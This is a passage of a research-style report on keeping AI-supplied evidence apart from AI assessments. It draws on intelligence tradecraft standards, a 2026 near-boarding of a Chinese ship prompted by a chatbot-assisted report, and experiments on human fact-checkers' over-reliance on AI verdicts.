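ODNI's reviewers grade a sample of each agency's reports. According to van Gelder, whose research group has tested the method, two raters agree on a score from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) for each standard except accuracy, and add written comments. A third rater then checks the result. For accuracy, raters instead label a report's judgments "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". These labels appear to describe how a report expresses its judgments rather than whether they proved right, which raters often couldn't know at the time.

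Van Gelder does not know whether ODNI adds the scores together, but expects managers would be tempted to. With eight numbered standards, the maximum would be 24. A report with hopeless logic that was excellent in every other respect would score 21, and so would an otherwise flawless report that lacked graphics where they would have helped. Multiplying the scores would be worse, because the missing graphics would reduce the product to zero.

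Raters also disagree. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) trained 15 people for two hours and had each score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly shortened version of ODNI's scale. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor.

| Number of raters averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
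| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

ODNI's use of three raters is therefore sensible, although they discuss their scores and the study's participants did not. The participants were postgraduates and graduates in the humanities, not intelligence officers, and real reports are harder to judge than self-contained puzzles.

The participants' comments are more worrying than the coefficients. One said that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had done it badly. Van Gelder explains that to score the distinguishing standard properly, a rater has to work out what a report assumes, including assumptions its author did not notice, but a tired rater can just look for a section called "Assumptions". Bishop reports that scores have risen steadily over the years, but better headings could account for some of that. Language models can easily produce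 such headings, so the weakness also matters for AI-assisted intelligence, such as a report on a Chinese ship in 2026.

### Do the standards make assessments more accurate?

Nobody outside the agencies knows whether the directive improves analysis. In their study of ODNI's role, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman distinguish three assumptions behind it: that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate conclusions. Their experiments support the first two to a degree. With basic training, novice raters agreed fairly well with one another, and their scores were moderately correlated with those of experienced evaluators. Those evaluators came from the team developing the platform used to write the reports, so they were not a fully independent standard.

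The experiments did not address accuracy. The researchers mention the historian Richard Immerman's remark that a small set of studies had found a link between outstanding tradecraft and accuracy, but they could not get access to those studies. They also quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who call the agencies' faith in process standards a "massive institutional bet".

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made over about six years. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The study did not test Directive 203, but a researcher could use its method to check whether US reports with high tradecraft scores are better calibrated than those with low scores. For example, events that US analysts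 call "very likely" should happen between 80% and 95% of the time. One obstacle is that many people in the intelligence community resist such measurement and prefer to have reviewers critique the analysis, according to *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman.

Even a disappointing result would not settle whether the distinguishing standard is worthwhile, because separating information from assumptions can show readers when to doubt a conclusion, even though it may not make the conclusion more accurate. If the 2002 estimate had set out the chain of inference from the truck to the stockpile, its conclusion would have been just as wrong, but a senator could have given it less weight. Accuracy scores alone would not measure that benefit, so researchers would have to compare the decisions of readers who see labelled and unlabelled versions of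 the same report.

### When reports travel without an assessment

The analysts' inferences caused much trouble, but the original reports could also have misled leaders. An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. He had made it up, and almost all of the agencies' information on the subject came from him.

On the American side, military intelligence officers handled Curveball's reports. According to the Senate committee, they largely only translated the reports and passed them on, and the agencies had no direct access to him. The only US intelligence official who had met Curveball raised doubts about him with the CIA. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman quote the reply from the deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force, who wrote that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two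 of warning". Serious doubts spread within the agencies after October 2002 but never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the United Nations about Iraq's weapons.

Analysts had used Curveball's claims in the estimate, so the raw reports had not bypassed them altogether. But an assessment of the source was missing at each stage. Powell could not have supplied one by reading the reports more carefully, because they were detailed and matched what the agencies already believed.

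The WMD Commission found a related problem in the president's daily brief, a set of short articles that often drew on the latest reporting. Repeated articles on one topic made the reporting seem confirmed, even if it all came from a single source. A president who treated the reports as independent would make the same mistake as the doctor who counts one shadow on an X-ray as two warnings. To prevent this, someone has to tell the reader when several reports share a source and whether that source is credible. Evidence-only assistance can leave out the adviser's conclusion about Iraq's weapons, but it still has to include an assessment of the evidence.

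## The AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned boarding and called off the operation. The episode became public on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

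### What CNN's sources said

The story relies on four anonymous sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. A long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows how CNN attributed the main claims.

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
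| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

CNN's account of the chatbot's part is brief. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (gathered from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific.

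The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error. But in the CNN text that Slashdot quotes, that analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error when they "dug deeper", so the person best placed to notice the mistake had missed it.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Officials may have learned that the cargo was harmless, or only that nothing supported the report's claim about it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination either. The published accounts do not name the chatbot or give the analyst's question, the manifest entry or the wording of the report. There is no official version. Schuler writes that the command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, but Raw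 Story says they declined to comment. The claim about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion, and nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

### An assessment that looked like evidence

If CNN's account is right, the error entered at the second of four steps.

| Step | Part of advice |
|---|---|
| The chatbot drew on manifest data, public information and signals intelligence | Evidence |
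| The chatbot concluded that the cargo was nuclear weapons components | Assessment |
| AI put the conclusion into the format of a standard report | None, since only the presentation changed |
| Commanders prepared to intercept the ship | None, since this was the decision itself |

None of the public accounts mentions the chatbot or the report recommending that the ship be boarded. If neither did, a ban on AI recommendations would have changed nothing. Wartime commanders who believe that a ship is carrying nuclear weapons components do not need anyone to suggest stopping it. The students with the simulated life-support system were in a similar position, because each diagnosis pointed to one repair.

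The third step probably made the second harder to see. Schuler reports that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers have long been able to treat a report's format as a rough sign that a trained person had examined the sources, but a language model can produce the format in seconds whether or not anyone has. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate also lost its "we assess" label for reasons of style, but it is not known whether the ship report ever had caveats or whether the AI removed any.

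The manifest entry would count as information, and the identification of the cargo as a judgment, under the directive that tells US analysts to separate the two. It is unclear whether the directive applied, because it governs analysis, not the raw reports that collectors pass on, and "standard intelligence report" could mean either. A reader who took the document for a raw report would have had even more reason to think that a source had reported the cargo, when a chatbot had inferred it.

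That difference affects how far a commander should believe the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot flags 90% of ships that carry nuclear weapons components and 0.1% of ships that do not. The chance that a flag is right depends on how likely such a cargo was beforehand (the prior):

chance that a flag is right = (prior × 0.9) / (prior × 0.9 + (1 − prior) × 0.001)

If one ship in 10,000 carries such a cargo and the analyst is screening ships at random, the answer is about 8%. If earlier intelligence had already raised the chance for this ship to one in 100, the answer is about 90%. A commander therefore needs to know why the analyst was looking at the ship, which the published accounts do not explain. The flag would add little if the chatbot had simply reused the earlier intelligence, and the 90% figure assumes that it did not.

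### Which safeguard would have caught it?

The answer depends on what went wrong in the second step. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up. The chatbot could instead have misread a real manifest entry or relied on an intercept that was wrong.

| Possible cause | Quoting the source documents | Marking the claim as an AI inference | Checking the cargo independently |
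|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invented the cargo | Exposes the error if someone reads the quotation | Warns readers | Exposes the error |
| The chatbot misread a real entry | Exposes the error if the reader understands the entry | Warns readers | Exposes the error |
| The manifest or an intercept was wrong | Does not expose the error | Warns readers, but about the wrong thing | Exposes the error if the check uses a different source |

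Quoting the documents takes little effort. If the report had put the manifest entry next to the claim about nuclear components, a reader could have compared them in a minute. But a quotation helps only readers who check it, and many of the life-support students did not check. Some readers may also lack access to the intercepts and would have to trust the chatbot's account of them.

Labeling a whole report as AI-assisted is less useful than noting which claims came from AI and whether anyone has confirmed them. Officials halted the operation after learning that AI had helped produce the report, which suggests that an earlier label might have led to earlier scrutiny. But they learned at the same time that the identification was wrong, so the incident does not show what a label alone would have done. A general label will also become less informative as analysts use AI for more of their work,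 because it would look the same on a report where AI fixed the headings and on one where it identified the cargo. A note attached to the claim itself, such as "a chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and nobody has confirmed this", would give a commander a specific reason to wait.

Of these safeguards, only the independent check could expose all three kinds of error. A closer look at the intelligence did stop the operation, but only at a late stage. Inspecting the shipper's records or asking an expert about the listed equipment would come closer to an independent check than asking a second chatbot to read the same manifest, which would not be independent.

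Checking takes time, and commanders in a war may have little of it, but skipping the check makes sense only if the delay would do great harm. In the more favourable case above, the flag has a 90% chance of being right and the commander would board the ship if no check were made, so the chance of a needless boarding is 10%. A check that always finds the truth is then worth making unless the delay would do more than a tenth as much harm as a needless boarding. Even a tenth of that harm is large, because a needless boarding could lead to armed conflict with China.

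Nobody seems to have been responsible for requiring such a check. Schuler writes that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the output. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, but apparently not how many, or how often chatbots had identified cargoes correctly. The incident therefore cannot show that analysts make more mistakes with AI than without it. Analysts without chatbots have also made mistakes, such as inferring a chemical arsenal from one tanker truck.

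Allowing the chatbot to report only what the documents contained might not have prevented the error either. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both ordinary factories and uranium enrichment plants use, the chatbot could have listed "vacuum pumps for uranium enrichment" as a finding, even though "for uranium enrichment" was an assessment. And if the manifest itself was false, even an accurate quotation would have misled the analyst.

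### McMahon's criteria for an AI tool

Two years before the incident became public, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, considered what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine US standards for analysis, those on distinguishing information from judgment and on considering alternatives. McMahon's paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, sets out criteria for an experiment and a sample prompt but gives no results from any chatbot.

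Its main example is a surveillance team following someone suspected of espionage. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. McMahon would require the tool to do the following:

- Cite the original documents and mark any language taken directly from them.
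- Report the facts without adding descriptions that imply a meaning.
- If it does interpret the facts, label the interpretation and cite a source for it, such as a definition of counter-surveillance.
- Revise its interpretation when the facts change, for example if a later report shows that someone else was driving.
- Give a plausible alternative explanation and say why it is less convincing than the main one.

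The first two requirements apply closely to the ship. "Nuclear weapons components" may have been an interpretation of the manifest, just as "drove evasively" is an interpretation of the stop lights. McMahon wants judgments to be plausible and to fit the evidence, but the plausibility test would have helped less here. A secret nuclear shipment during a war with Iran was probably plausible enough, which may be why commanders acted on it.

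Even consistently correct labels would not be enough, because a language model can sort its answer into information, assumptions and judgments without having based the judgments on the information and assumptions it lists. McMahon partly anticipates this problem by citing a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that an AI system's explanation should correctly reflect how it produced its output. An experiment that scored only the layout of the answers would miss the problem. A better one would change a fact that the tool had labelled as important and check whether its judgment changed too.

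McMahon also proposed adding a requirement to the directive that analysts who use generative AI "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The concern was that analysts would let the tool's judgment replace their own, as studies had found other office workers doing. ODNI does not appear to have adopted this wording. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that the standards must now cover the data given to an AI system, a record of the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model.

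The proposed wording might not have stopped the report on the ship. McMahon deliberately limited it to analysts' judgments and left out the large volumes of data that AI may have processed beforehand. An analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying may see this as looking up a fact, and therefore as data processing. The rule would apply only if the analyst recognised the answer as a judgment, and failing to recognise this is the mistake the rule is supposed to prevent. A requirement to record prompts would apply whether or not the analyst recognised it.

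### AI as co-author and AI as critic

Intelligence agencies have adopted these tools quickly. In 2024, some managers banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents, according to SCSP and ASPI's *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by two think tanks. Since then, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has told a conference that AI had written an intelligence report and called AI a co-worker, according to Liberty Nation News' *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said that it could not wait for a "risk-free approach", according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026).

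An AI co-worker could draft a report, in which case its assessment may be the first one the analyst sees, or it could test a conclusion the analyst has already formed. If the same model drafts a report and then tests it using the same documents, its approval adds little, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again.

Three articles published in September 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, discuss how such tools change analysts' work. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes all intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both their senses and their "sense-making" (in this report's terms, collecting evidence and assessing it) to an intelligence service. On that view, the ship's case involved a second delegation. The commanders had delegated sense-making to an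 analyst, who passed some of it to a chatbot, apparently without the commanders' knowledge.

Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, is more worried about speed. Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward analysts for work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes it harder for them to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson thinks these pressures rarely cause immediate errors, so an agency may not notice the damage until it is widespread. The ship case was unusual because the error surfaced within one operation. A less dramatic claim in an equally polished report might never have been rechecked.

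In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier sees more danger in moving too slowly. The article calls for new investments and policies to reorganise intelligence work around software, and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete before they realise it. Schlickenmaier's earlier *Agile Analysis* gave a similar warning and proposed that analysts, collectors, data engineers and software developers produce reports together in a seven-step process. Speed matters here because a correct report on a nuclear shipment is useless once the ship has unloaded. But the analyst's report on the Chinese ship was fast enough and lacked only an equally fast check.

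Software might help with that. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished report usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the analyst's doubts about sources. With AI, an analyst could record each step, and readers could search the record. In the ship's case, such a record could have shown at once that the identification came from a chatbot. But it would also be much longer than a report, and a commander with aircraft in the air is unlikely to read it. It would be more useful to a staff officer assigned to trace the one or two claims on which an operation depends.

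IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, designed a programme called REASON to use AI as a critic. The analyst writes a draft, and the software suggests further evidence and comments on strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. The analyst then decides which suggestions to accept and remains responsible for the conclusion. This is the programme's aim, and its benefit has not been demonstrated. The comments also involve judgment, since calling an argument weak is an assessment of it, and an analyst may accept a bad criticism as readily as a bad conclusion.

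Still, a critic of this kind could have asked the analyst what supported the claim about nuclear components besides the chatbot's answer. The critic might have exposed the error by searching for new evidence about the cargo, but it might have found nothing wrong if it had only reviewed the draft's logic, because a report can be logical and still be wrong about what a ship is carrying.

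## Fact-checkers shown the AI's evidence, its verdict or both

An AI critic that comments on an analyst's draft still judges it. Evidence-only assistance is more cautious because it hides the AI's conclusion, and researchers have tested it on people who check facts. In a fact-check, the search results and quotations are the evidence, and the verdict that a statement is accurate or inaccurate is an assessment. There is no recommendation, so the experiments test the distinction between evidence and assessment, which most of the cockpit studies did not.

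In the most direct test, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI fact-checker, split its output into parts, and showed different parts to different groups. Their paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, studies how people can supervise AI systems that already outperform them.

### The task and the AI checker

The experiment used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, might say that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

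The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Break the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain what the quotations show about each claim and give a verdict on it.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is.

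The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 usable runs called a sentence accurate, for example, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. This measure worked fairly well, since the checker was right more often when its confidence was higher.

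The AI's verdicts were correct on 87.7% of all the sentences. Paid volunteers who searched the web without AI help averaged 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several volunteers scored 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored only 60.5% and the volunteers' majority verdict scored 71.3%. Because people could still improve on the AI's verdicts there, the researchers used these sentences to look for the best form of help.

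### Ten groups of raters

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated sentences on which the AI had low or moderate confidence. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results with quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw other combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, including one that saw only the overall verdict. The last group saw a "debate" made up of one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The groups with AI help also saw warnings that the AI could be wrong.

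The table compares three of the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| Shown to raters | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Jain and colleagues do not state the 45%, but it follows from the other two figures in that row. They also give the unaided overall score as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in others. Only the lower figure fits the breakdown, because 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 is about 67.4. Evidence therefore raised accuracy by six points, or by four if the higher figure is right.

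Search results with quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing accuracy when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they over-relied on it in the strict sense, doing much worse than people with no help.

A verdict shown with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict caused a statistically significant increase in over-reliance, but either may still be unsafe. Accuracy on the AI's errors fell in these groups too, and the largest fall was almost as big as the one that reached significance. Reasoning can also reveal a verdict that isn't shown. In the researchers' example, the AI's summary begins "Multiple sources confirm that strawberries are a source of Vitamin C", so the label "accurate" would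 add little.

The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit of evidence alone. The harm had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if the display had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The overall benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023. Because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same baseline, one could easily have reached that level by luck. A standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below 0.006. Evidence alone was also not significantly better overall than evidence with reasoning and verdicts.

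The researchers also offered some people double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. This did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and those who saw the verdicts and reasoning still relied on them too much.

Accuracy was almost unchanged with search results alone (68.7%) and with the debate (64.9%). The researchers suggest that people may have ignored both. If so, evidence-only assistance helped because the AI picked a few quotations from a long list of results. Even with the AI's verdict on the sentence hidden, its assessment of which sources were relevant still shaped what people saw.

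### How often can the AI be wrong before its verdict does harm?

Two other experiments compared evidence with a fuller answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge 20 claims each, which other people had written to be hard to check. Sixteen participants saw only the claim, 16 saw ten Wikipedia passages, and 16 saw a GPT-3.5 explanation that included its verdict. Of the remaining two groups, one saw both the passages and the explanation, and the other saw a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim.

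People who saw only the claim were correct 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw the passages and 74% for those who saw the explanation. The gain from evidence was larger than at Google DeepMind, probably because participants there could search the web even without AI help. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were correct only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those with the passages and 49% for those with only the claim.

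Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. People who saw both took slightly longer than those who saw only the passages, and they answered correctly 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. The opposing explanations raised this to 56%, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the single explanation would have been right.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers made 30% of the details wrong. Everyone saw the AI's answer. One group could check it against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%), but they accepted very different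 shares of the answers (71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%). These figures imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. They also imply that people rejected about 16% of the right answers with the paragraphs, compared with 2% with the explanation.

In all three experiments, the fuller answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The formula for the break-even error rate of a command display also applies here, and gives how often the AI can be wrong before evidence alone becomes the better choice.

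| Experiment | Fuller answer's gain when the AI was right | Its loss when the AI was wrong | Break-even error rate | AI's actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 30% | 22% |
| Jain and colleagues, doubtful sentences | 7 points | 19 points | 26% | 40% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 26% | 30% |

The rates explain why the experiments seem to disagree. Si and colleagues found that fact-checkers were about as accurate with the explanation as with the passages because the AI's error rate was somewhat below break-even. The AI in the other two experiments was wrong more often than that, and fact-checkers were more accurate with the evidence. However, none of these overall differences was statistically significant, and the three rates could be similar by coincidence, since the tasks and displays differed.

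The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. For someone compiling a medical database, accepting a wrong figure may do three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The break-even error rate calculated from Irons and colleagues' results would then fall from 26% to about 10%.

The AI was wrong on only 12% of the 1,918 sentences in the Google DeepMind study, which suggests that verdicts would help more than evidence on the easier sentences. Jain and colleagues found that where the AI was more confident, fact-checkers did better with some fuller displays than with evidence alone. But the AI by itself did better still on those sentences, so there was little reason to involve a person.

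### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches, accepting the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and using the people's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided people, and to 91.3% with people who saw the AI's evidence. The combination beat both the AI and the people working separately, a result known as complementarity.

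The gain is small because the doubtful sentences make up only 15% of the total. The AI was about 92% correct on the rest, so:

overall accuracy = 0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × people's accuracy on doubtful sentences

Each extra point of accuracy on the doubtful sentences adds only 0.15 points to overall accuracy. The accuracy of people's majority answers on those sentences rose from 71.3% without help to 84.5% with evidence, which accounts for the two-point overall improvement.

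Some of that rise may have come from practice rather than evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the 84.5% came from a later round that was open to people who had taken part before. In a final round with more practised raters in every group, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters shown evidence. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the system might be less accurate on new ones.

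In that final round, individual raters without help were 74.1% correct on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%, and seeing the AI's evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Those who saw the AI's complete output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those with no help. Deferring to an AI that is right 60% of the time lowers accuracy more for a person who is right 74% of the time than for one who is right 67% of the time. A display that suits beginners may therefore need to change as they improve.

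*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, including Jain, 2026), a follow-up study, found even less to gain. It used confidence to route questions about facts, long documents, science and deception between people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The AI alone was 68.9% correct, and the best combination with people reached 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The people's majority answer was right and the AI's wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added no more than 8.9 points. The AI's confidence did not identify those questions, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

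On one set of short factual questions, the AI got 98.3% right and people got 81.7%, so Xu and colleagues left that set out of the routing test. Where they did ask people for help with the least certain questions, showing them the AI's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions where the AI was right. The researchers did not test evidence alone, so their results do not show whether evidence alone would have helped people catch more of the AI's errors. The results do show that a good display helps little if nobody can tell which questions to send to people.

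### When people see the verdict before they look for evidence

People can also collect the evidence themselves after seeing the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 hard questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how likely they thought each of a question's two possible answers was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

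After doing research meant to expose the AI's mistakes, people became more confident in its answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. They ended up 74% correct, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, and they did no better, at 73%. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

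Participants' comments suggest one reason. Many treated a failure to find anything against the AI's answer as support for it. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." That inference is reasonable for someone likely to have found such reasoning if it existed, but not for a layperson with 20 minutes to learn the law of evidence.

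Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, and people did best when they did not consult the model. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy can produce complementarity without anyone catching an error, and it offers no protection against the model's errors once the model is more accurate than the person on every question.

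*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and the AI's confidence in it. Two documents the AI had used were one click away on the same screen. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation changed this significantly. Almost everyone opened at least one document, and 64% opened both for every claim.

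The design explains much of the difference from the other experiments. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research, so they could avoid endorsing a wrong verdict without working out whether the claim was true. The researchers had originally asked for a true-or-false answer, but in early trials people concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. Every participant saw the AI's verdict, so the 35.7% may include people who would have made the same mistake unaided, and the experiment can't show whether hiding the verdict would have been better.

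The two experiments also differed in how decisive the evidence was. Warren and colleagues supplied documents that dealt directly with each claim, which ordinary readers could compare with the verdict. Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find their own sources in fields they did not know, and many never found anything decisive. Seeing the AI's answer probably did less harm in Warren and colleagues' experiment because participants had better evidence to check it against.

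Recchia and colleagues may still have been right to show the answer. Their participants were close to guessing before they saw it, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied GPT-4. A tool that showed only evidence would have helped more only if people could have used that evidence to reach the right answer at least that often. The experiment did not test such a tool.

### Good evidence behind a wrong verdict

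In the Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues sorted results by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was good. When the verdict was wrong, the AI may have misjudged good sources or relied on bad ones. Raters who saw only the sources had a chance to correct the first kind of mistake, but hiding the verdict would not have protected them from the second. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate these cases.

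An experiment on AI fact-checkers without human users shows that the first kind of failure occurs. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tracked whether the evidence needed to settle a claim had reached the AI before it gave its verdict. They first made the search easy by giving the system small collections that contained the right passages. The system wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking enough evidence, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave no verdict on 15 of those 33, and automatic checks overruled its verdict on the other 18.

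One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them, and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false. It then entered "supported" as its verdict, and an automatic check changed this to "not enough information". A person who saw only the retrieved sentence could have answered correctly in seconds.

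When the researchers had the same system search about 20 million Wikipedia passages or large web archives, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. For the Wikipedia claims, the model received complete evidence less often. Showing people only the evidence does not fix this problem. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia passages contained everything needed to check the claim 81.5% of the time, and people were much less accurate when they did not. A reader cannot easily tell that a decisive passage is missing from a list of ten relevant ones.

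People may also respond to the presence of evidence without reading it. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that sources reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Yet Warren and colleagues point out that participants opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim's team had also checked that the sources were accurate, but commercial chatbots' citations can misrepresent a source or refer to one that does not exist, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). The paper also notes that adding sources can make people more confident in an answer.

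The same concern applies to experts. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of doctors working on dermatology cases, warns that a citation may increase reliance whether or not it supports the advice. It proposes an experiment that would present right and wrong advice with citations that support it, citations that only share its topic, citations that contradict it, or no citations. If citations that only shared its topic made wrong advice as persuasive as supporting citations did, a list of sources would be a safeguard only if someone had checked what the sources say.

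## Decision aids that give reasons without a recommendation

A fact-checker can read a quotation and decide what it proves, but many decision aids have nothing to quote because they calculate an answer from facts such as a patient's symptoms or a house's age and location. To help without giving that answer, they have to show how each fact bears on the possible answers and let the person choose.

Researchers usually call the aid's answer a "recommendation", even when it is only an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a price estimate. Most of the experiments below test the effect of showing people an assessment. Two experiments, on hiring and on screening ideas, involve advice about what to do.

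### Miller's proposal

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an approach called *evaluative AI*. As Kornowicz (2024) explains in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, such an aid might list diseases A and C as the most likely diagnoses and give evidence for and against each, instead of diagnosing the patient with disease A. The doctor decides which to examine and when. Miller drew on research suggesting that people first narrow their options by intuition and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain.

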